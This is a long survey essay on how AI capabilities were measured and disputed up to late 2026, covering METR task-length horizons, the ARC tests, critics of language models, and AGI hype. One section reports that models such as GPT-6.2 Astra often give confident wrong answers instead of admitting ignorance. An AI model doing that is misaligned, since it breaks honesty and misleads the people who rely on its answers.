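GPT-3's arithmetic shows why loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. A version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit sums only about half the time, and the loss formula gave no warning that the full model would solve nearly all of them. Scoring can explain some sudden gains. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets 59%. Either way, researchers had to test abilities directly. (Whether a model that predicts text also understands it is a separate dispute.)

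### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The best-known direct test comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared AI systems by the length of the tasks they could finish, measured by how long the tasks take people. Their method had five steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list. One that took about an hour was to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The longest took 30 hours.
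2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and used the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. The average was a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very slow attempts.
3. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.
4. They fitted a curve to each system's successes and failures. If t is the length of a task, the curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's 50% time horizon, since the chance is one half when t equals h.
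5. They plotted each system's horizon against its release date.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a typical β of 0.86. According to the curve, it has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Over that period the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

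Growth then seemed to speed up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The change of tasks accounted for part of the difference, as the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

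### Extending the line

To extrapolate, take a working week as 40 hours and use it as the 50% horizon in November 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 2.1 doublings away. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 5.6 doublings away. The dates then depend on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
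| 12 months | Late 2028 | Mid-2032 |

An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon were half as long, every date would come one doubling later, which is less than four months at the fastest rate.

The doubling time could lengthen or shorten, depending on how quickly companies add computing power and find better training methods. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts the growth in available computing power at about threefold a year, which requires enormous and rising investment. Progress would slow if that money ran out, and could speed up if AI took over more AI research.

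In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year's end, but she guessed higher in case progress had sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. METR measured a horizon of about 40 hours in November, which is above her first guess and well below her second, although the set of tasks had changed in the meantime.

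Cotra also questions whether a year-long project is a single task. A team can divide a large project into pieces, but ten more people would be little help to a programmer fixing one bug. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, AI systems that reliably handle two-week tasks might manage whole projects long before the table suggests. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a project well may take months and people do better work when they understand the whole.

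### The Epoch index and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also shows rapid progress. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of scores, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. This is useful because old benchmarks become too easy for new models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Wiblin reports that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and has risen faster since September 2024.

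Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted later results on four measures of AI progress. Progress had sped up on three of them, including the index and METR's horizons. The best explanation was the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress among these models was two to three times as fast as among earlier ones. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies have worked hardest to improve.

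Mathematics provides the most striking case. Epoch built FrontierMath from unpublished problems with answers that a computer can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at research level. FrontierMath is one of several mathematics tests combined in the third measure that sped up. Beyond tests, Williams reports that in 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI systems solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

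Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that they can no longer tell the best models apart. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit. But success in mathematics, such as the Riemann proof, is weaker evidence of ability in work that a computer cannot check.

### Objections to the trend

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and businesspeople share METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. That conclusion holds only if the measurements are sound and the tasks resemble real jobs, and critics have questioned both.

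Before the November update, the test was almost too easy to measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough to show its limits. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and had estimated the rest. The new, longer tasks make it easier to tell strong models apart, but METR still had to estimate how long people would take.

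Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans affects METR's time horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. A consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time.

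A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so progress in those years looks faster on the graph than it was.

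This cannot explain the pace since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Reaching 40 hours by the autumn of 2026 took 5.3 doublings in about nineteen months, or one every 3.6 months, all of them above the easy range. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more generally that no measure of AI ability has equal units like those of a thermometer. If so, nobody can say that ability itself is growing exponentially. But a forecast that AI will finish month-long software tasks by a certain date does not need equal units, and people can check it.

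The tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic score, which much real work lacks. Companies can use such scores to train a model by having it attempt a problem many times and reinforcing whatever led to success. Wiblin therefore thinks METR is testing roughly what AI does best. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This suggests that AI will take longer to manage messy work, not that it never will. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

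The November update added tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap, but one round of testing cannot show how quickly it is closing.

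GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a little over two hours, which METR calls its 50% time horizon, but few employers would accept a worker who fails that often. METR found that on tasks near this length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. The horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter, so at the current pace it reaches any given length about eight months after the 50% horizon does.

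Higher reliability would take longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, the horizon for 99% success is about 1/69 of the horizon for 50%, a gap of six doublings, or 22 months at the current pace. METR expects highly reliable horizons to grow at a similar rate but has too few suitable tasks to measure them.

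The people METR timed were also new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI systems succeeded at the rate the contractors' times predicted. A 40-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee only two to eight hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It uses an estimate, based on Epoch's index, that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's data and 177 times the one implied by Google's, which works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

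Known differences account for much of this gap. If METR's 40 hours is a 50% horizon, the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons gives an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, well below the 26.7 hours that Naam criticises. If the companies' estimates assume people who already know the code, the comparable figure falls to between half an hour and an hour and a half. Messier work could explain much of the rest. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may be impossible as stated. If more than a fifth were, no AI could reach 80% on the whole set.

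Naam's evidence about speed is harder to explain in this way. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. A constant difference between real work and test tasks would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but if the slower growth continues, the dates in the table will be too early for ordinary research work even if they are right for METR's tasks.

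## Critics of language models and the tests of their claims, 2018 to 2026

While researchers measured how fast AI systems were improving, critics argued that good test scores hid a basic weakness. Some thought neural networks fail on anything unlike their training data. Others thought language models handle words without knowing what they mean. Later systems overcame most of the specific failures these critics described. Complaints about reliability have held up better, and no test result could disprove some of the claims about understanding.

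### Even numbers and odd numbers

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, set out his case in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He listed ten concerns, including that networks need too much data and give answers that people cannot fully trust. He argued that many of these concerns arise because a network can fill the gaps between its training examples but cannot go beyond them.

His simplest evidence was a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, and then tested them on other numbers. They copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones. Given 1111 (15), for example, a network produced 1110 (14). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" fitted the training data equally well. A person would assume the rule was to copy every digit, but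 the networks behaved as if the last digit had to be 0.

Marcus saw the same weakness in the larger networks of 2018. Sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages averaged 75% correct, but only 36% after researchers inserted a distracting sentence. He also listed questions that people answer without training, such as whether a polyester shirt could go into a salad, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the pin or the carrot. He thought deep learning had little to offer such problems. He added that deep learning could not learn from a definition, whereas a person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately say who has one.

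Language models can now do all of this. They answer the questions about shirts and carrots, and since GPT-3 they have been able to use an invented word after reading its definition. Marcus underestimated what neural networks could learn. It is harder to say whether he was wrong about their ability to go beyond their training examples, because the training text now covers so much that few everyday questions fall outside it.

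Marcus made a bolder case four years later in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for *Nautilus* magazine. He argued that the scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, not comprehension, and that they might not last. In one of his tests, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus also cited a contest in the computer game NetHack, which builds a new dungeon for every game. A program of hand-written rules had beaten the best neural network by about three to one.

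The essay suggested that deep learning might already be reaching diminishing returns, and this was wrong. Models soon stopped making mistakes like the one about grape juice, and the tasks they could finish kept getting longer. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay argued that scaling would not lead to AGI. Two years after the essay, in *Deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he said he would raise the same concerns again. The narrower claim about scaling is harder to dismiss, partly because developers did not rely on scaling alone.

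### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

Testing whether a system can go beyond its training data requires problems unlike anything in that data. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a set of such problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may owe its skill to its programmers.

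This was also Chollet's answer to the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. He thought that no single task could demonstrate intelligence unless the task was to learn many new ones. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, his formula for each task is:

**intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)**

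Priors are what the system already knows that helps with the task, and experience is what it sees while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the final test differs greatly from that experience. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition. The full definition averages the result over a range of tasks.

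Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet also made a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as keeping the largest shape and deleting the others, and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and being inside something.

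The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for unusually long. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the foundation that now runs the tests, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger barely raised scores. According to the foundation, even the models of early 2026 did poorly if they had to answer without reasoning first. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made the breakthrough in late 2024. Marcus can fairly say that predicting more text with a larger network had not been enough, but o1 and o3 were still language models, with a new kind of training added.

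The foundation responded with harder tests. A typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with half a minute for an original one. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small computer games without instructions. The player sees a grid and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player has to discover what these actions do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the number people take.

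*PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the most recent results for the other two tests:

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, winner of the 2020 contest | 53.5%, winner of the 2024 contest |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24%, winner of the 2025 contest | 91.25%, winner of the 2026 contest |
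| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1%, best models at launch | 81.2% in the standard set-up, 100% in a developer's own (December 2026) |

The last row changed within months. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it invented.

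*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises the gap between the two scores. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. A person playing the game remembers what they were just thinking, so OpenAI's harness seems a reasonable way to test what the system can do. The standard harness is better for comparing companies. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

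A more serious doubt is whether ARC scores measure what Chollet defined. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, perhaps by accident. When it tested Gemini 3 on puzzles that contained only numbers, the model's reasoning mentioned the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Faisal also mentions a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the winning score of a year earlier. A system that small has no broad knowledge of the world, so its score supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the tests may measure skill at one type of puzzle.

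The scores also leave out much of the effort that Chollet's definition includes. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them or the training beforehand. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $19,000 in computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy on the earlier tests can differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

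A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is much stronger evidence than a high score on a school exam that an AI system can handle unfamiliar problems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used a freely available model and did no training on the test games. It tried a few moves at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which contradicts the claim that language models always fail on unfamiliar problems.

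The contests also bear on Marcus's advice to combine neural networks with symbols. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program without a neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the best neural entry of 2025, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either achieved alone. Frieder's much stronger system also relied on symbols, since its agents wrote and tested ordinary programs for the puzzles. Marcus was right that exact rules are useful, but in Frieder's system a neural network wrote them, so people did not have to.

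### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple studied what happens to reasoning models as a problem gets longer, using four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 and 10 need 1,023.

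The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On small puzzles the direct models did as well or better, and used fewer words. On medium ones the reasoning models did better. On large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, by about ten discs in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not prevent the collapse.

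Alex Lawsen published *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) within days of the original paper and thanked the model Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. The reply objected that the test confused reasoning with writing out the answer, because it required models to list every move and their output had a maximum length. It also pointed out that the researchers had marked models as failing some of the larger river-crossing puzzles when those puzzles had no solution. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but some of the puzzles were in fact impossible.

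The length limit explains only part of the result. At roughly ten tokens a move, 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models could use. Ten discs need only about 10,000, so a small error rate better explains the failures there. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake. At 99%, the chance is about one in 30,000. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model has learned the method.

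In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They asked for one move at a time and chose each by a vote among several answers. People had worked out how to divide the task and supplied the method, so the experiment did not test whether the models could plan it. But the result shows that the collapse was not a fixed limit on systems built from language models. The Apple study is still fair evidence that the models of early 2025 could not carry out a long procedure reliably on their own.

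### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate, and such a system has access only to the words.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it notices which words tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller said the octopus would be no help, because it does not know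 what bears or sticks are.

The octopus thought experiment makes a prediction that people can test, unlike Searle's Chinese room, whose answers are perfect by design. Language models give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. A defender of the argument can reply that the models have read about bear attacks, while the octopus had seen only two people's messages. But that makes the difference one of the amount and variety of text, and Bender and Koller had argued that more text would not solve the problem.

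An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2022 suggests how a network could learn from text alone about something it has never seen. They trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. The network built up a picture of the game in order to predict the moves, and the researchers could work out from its internal activity which pieces were on which squares. When they changed that activity to alter a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

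A board game is far simpler than the world, and a network that keeps track of a board may still have no intentions. Bender and Koller's argument also applies less well to today's models than to those of 2020, because developers now give models signals from outside the text by training them on images and rewarding them when a program runs or a proof passes a check.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Most of their paper was about environmental and social harms, but the phrase became shorthand for the idea that models only repeat what people have written. Marcus explained it in his Nautilus essay as "repeating a lot, understanding little". That idea is no longer tenable as a description of what models produce, since AI systems now prove theorems that nobody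 had proved before. The related claim that models mean nothing by their words is as hard to test as Searle's argument.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was less interested in what machines can never do than in why people keep expecting success too soon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, attributed overconfidence to four fallacies:

- Progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
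- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- Words such as "reading" or "learning" mean the same thing when people apply them to a program.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine can have it without anything like a body.

Mitchell's fallacy about narrow tasks is the first-step fallacy again. Language models are an awkward case for it, because predicting the next word looked like a narrow task but turned out to require many abilities. Their success shows that progress on a narrow task sometimes leads to much broader abilities, but it is still not safe to assume that it will. Mitchell wrote in her 2021 introduction that self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions had all proved harder to build than people expected. Conversational programs improved enormously within two years, and driverless taxis now carry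 passengers in several cities, but household robots have progressed more slowly.

Her warning about easy and hard tasks has more support. In the spring of 2026, leading models could write large programs but scored below 1% on games that untrained people finish in minutes. By September, GPT-6 Astra played those games more efficiently than most people, so such a gap is a poor guide to which tasks will still be difficult for models a year later.

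A summary of a talk by Mitchell in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) gives an example of the misleading words. If a program extracts facts from a document, people naturally say that it "reads" and then credit it with everything else a human reader does. That caution applies however good the program is. The claim about bodies has held up less well, at least for desk work. Systems without bodies now do much that people once thought depended on physical experience, although this is little evidence about nursing or plumbing.

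### Two arguments from impossibility

Marcus, Mitchell and Chollet all thought that better methods might succeed. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no method could. Their argument has two main premises:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the human brain and body.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer reproduce its behaviour.

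Landgrebe and Smith called a system complex if its parts and interactions keep changing, so that its past is not a representative sample of its future. A conversation, unlike a jet engine, may not follow the same equations tomorrow as today, because either person can change the subject, the purpose or the meaning of a word at any moment. They inferred that a machine trained on past conversations would never master open-ended talk.

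Recent Turing tests are strong evidence against that prediction, particularly the Finnish games that lasted up to 100 minutes. The argument's weak point is its second premise. Weather is also a complex system that nobody can predict exactly, but forecasts for the next few days are good enough to be useful. People cannot predict each other's conversation exactly either. To match human ability, a machine needs to cope with change about as well as a person does, which may not require an exact model of a human brain.

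Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered something closer to a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer with ideal conditions and showed that the job would still take too long:

1. The engineer can collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, without errors, and can use any learning method.
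2. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that does something a person might do. It need only succeed noticeably more often than a program that chooses at random.
3. If a fast method could always do this, it could also solve another problem quickly. In that problem, someone has to tell data that a short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance.
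4. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for that problem. If they are right, the engineer has none either.

Here "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Without such a method, slightly larger problems can take longer than the age of the universe. The researchers concluded that, in practice, nobody can make human-like AI by learning from data, and that systems that seem human-like are "decoys".

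Few experts would question the proof's assumption about hard problems, but Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at Toronto, objected in 2024 to its assumption about the data. The theorem is about a method that works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns contrived to be as hard as possible to learn, whereas engineers need a method that works for the behaviour people actually show. Similarly, no known method quickly solves every possible scheduling problem, yet airlines schedule their crews every day. To repair the proof, its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the contrived cases, and consider which patterns a particular kind of network learns easily.

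A similar proof would show that no fast method can learn every way of labelling pictures, yet neural networks learned the way people label them. Good performance on a task can show that a theorem does not apply to it, though it cannot refute the theorem. Language models imitate human writing well, which suggests that this part of human behaviour, at least, is not one of the hard cases.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

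Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning gives good answers much of the time but that people cannot fully trust them. This concern, one of ten he listed, still applies to language models, which produce falsehoods in the same confident tone as facts, a problem called hallucination.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they do not know. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, put this share at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4%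 for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates are shares of the questions a model does not know the answers to, not of all questions. If two models each know the answers to 80% of the questions, a model with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 12% of all the questions, and a model with a rate of 4% gives wrong answers to fewer than 1%.

The wide range suggests that frequent guessing results partly from how developers train their models. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, pointed out that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing, as a student does on a multiple-choice exam. Developers can change that incentive, although a model that declines to answer too often is less useful. Marcus was right that bigger models would not automatically become trustworthy, but the low rates for Google's models count against the stronger view that every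 language model must guess when it doesn't have the answer.

### The Riemann proof

Critics find results in mathematics the hardest to explain away. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many lie below any given number. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count.

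Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that such a program verifies each step, but people still have to check that the statement in the code is the one they wanted to prove. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed the result as a proof of the classical conjecture.

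According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, but the proof does not show that a model could have found it alone. The result also fits a limit described in the spring in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, where the foundation thought that reasoning models could automate a field if they had enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers. Lean provides that check. The foundation plans to release another test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 to measure whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

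So far nobody can read the proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at an ordinary written version passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have learned little about why.

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned of something like this ten weeks earlier. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A person who finds a proof usually comes to understand the problem and can teach others, but a machine can produce the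 proof without anyone learning much from it. In June, Harris (2026) had similarly written in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the main goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

The medallists' objection is about what people gain from mathematics, so another proof that nobody can read would not answer it. A short, clear explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true would answer much of it, and an AI system might write one. That explanation would still not answer Searle and Bender, who doubt that the machine itself understands anything.

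## Criticism of AGI as an ideology and a business claim, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The two companies said the money would help build AGI, although nobody knew whether anyone could build it.

Most earlier critics disputed what machines could do. A newer group, mainly social scientists and researchers on AI's social effects, studies what the people who promise AGI believe, who pays them and how governments respond to them. Whether AGI is close or impossible does not settle whether these criticisms are right.

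### How a promise attracts money

The sociology of expectations studies how beliefs about a future technology affect whether and how people build it. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described the process in the early 1990s, roughly as follows:

1. Researchers or companies promise that a technology will do something valuable.
2. Funders who find the promise plausible pay for work on it. Other researchers describe their own projects in the same terms to get a share.
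3. The promise becomes an obligation. Those who took the money have to show progress, and rivals have to join in or explain why they have not.
4. The money buys equipment and trains people, so this line of work gets easier to continue and others get harder to start.

Chip makers long planned around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Each company spent heavily to keep up because it expected its rivals to do the same, so the forecast came true partly because people believed it. But the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project showed that belief alone is not enough.

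Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades if the product disappoints, whereas "deep hype" rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which is hard to disprove. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

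The vagueness of the term AGI helps companies that promise to build it, because each audience can interpret the promise as it likes. It also makes it easier for them to carry on after a failure. A new kind of insulin has failed if it does not control blood sugar, but AGI has no such test, and OpenAI moved from video games and a robot hand to language models without changing its stated goal. In April 2025 the company raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, a record fundraising for a private technology firm.

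Investors can pay such prices without expecting AGI. If an investor thinks a company has a 2% chance of becoming worth $20 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, a stake is worth buying at a valuation of up to $400 billion. Large investments are therefore weak evidence that investors think AGI is likely.

Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that company leaders change their forecasts to suit funding cycles and competition. The paper supports this with a selection of their statements, which is weak evidence. The case would be stronger if leaders' forecasts got shorter just before their companies raised money, while those of researchers with nothing to sell did not. The idea of deep hype also fits some promises better than others. It fits less well when a forecast can be checked fairly soon, such as the one Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in 2025 that AGI would begin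 to arrive in 2030.

### A myth that outlives its failures

Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, ask why the idea of a thinking machine survived so many disappointments. By "myth" they mean a set of beliefs that spreads through a culture and affects what people do, whether or not it is true. They find five beliefs in this one:

- Thinking is calculation with symbols.
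- The brain is equivalent to a computer.
- A thinking machine is feasible in the near future.
- Computer scientists are heroes who are about to build it.
- Computers will surpass people in every field and change all of society.

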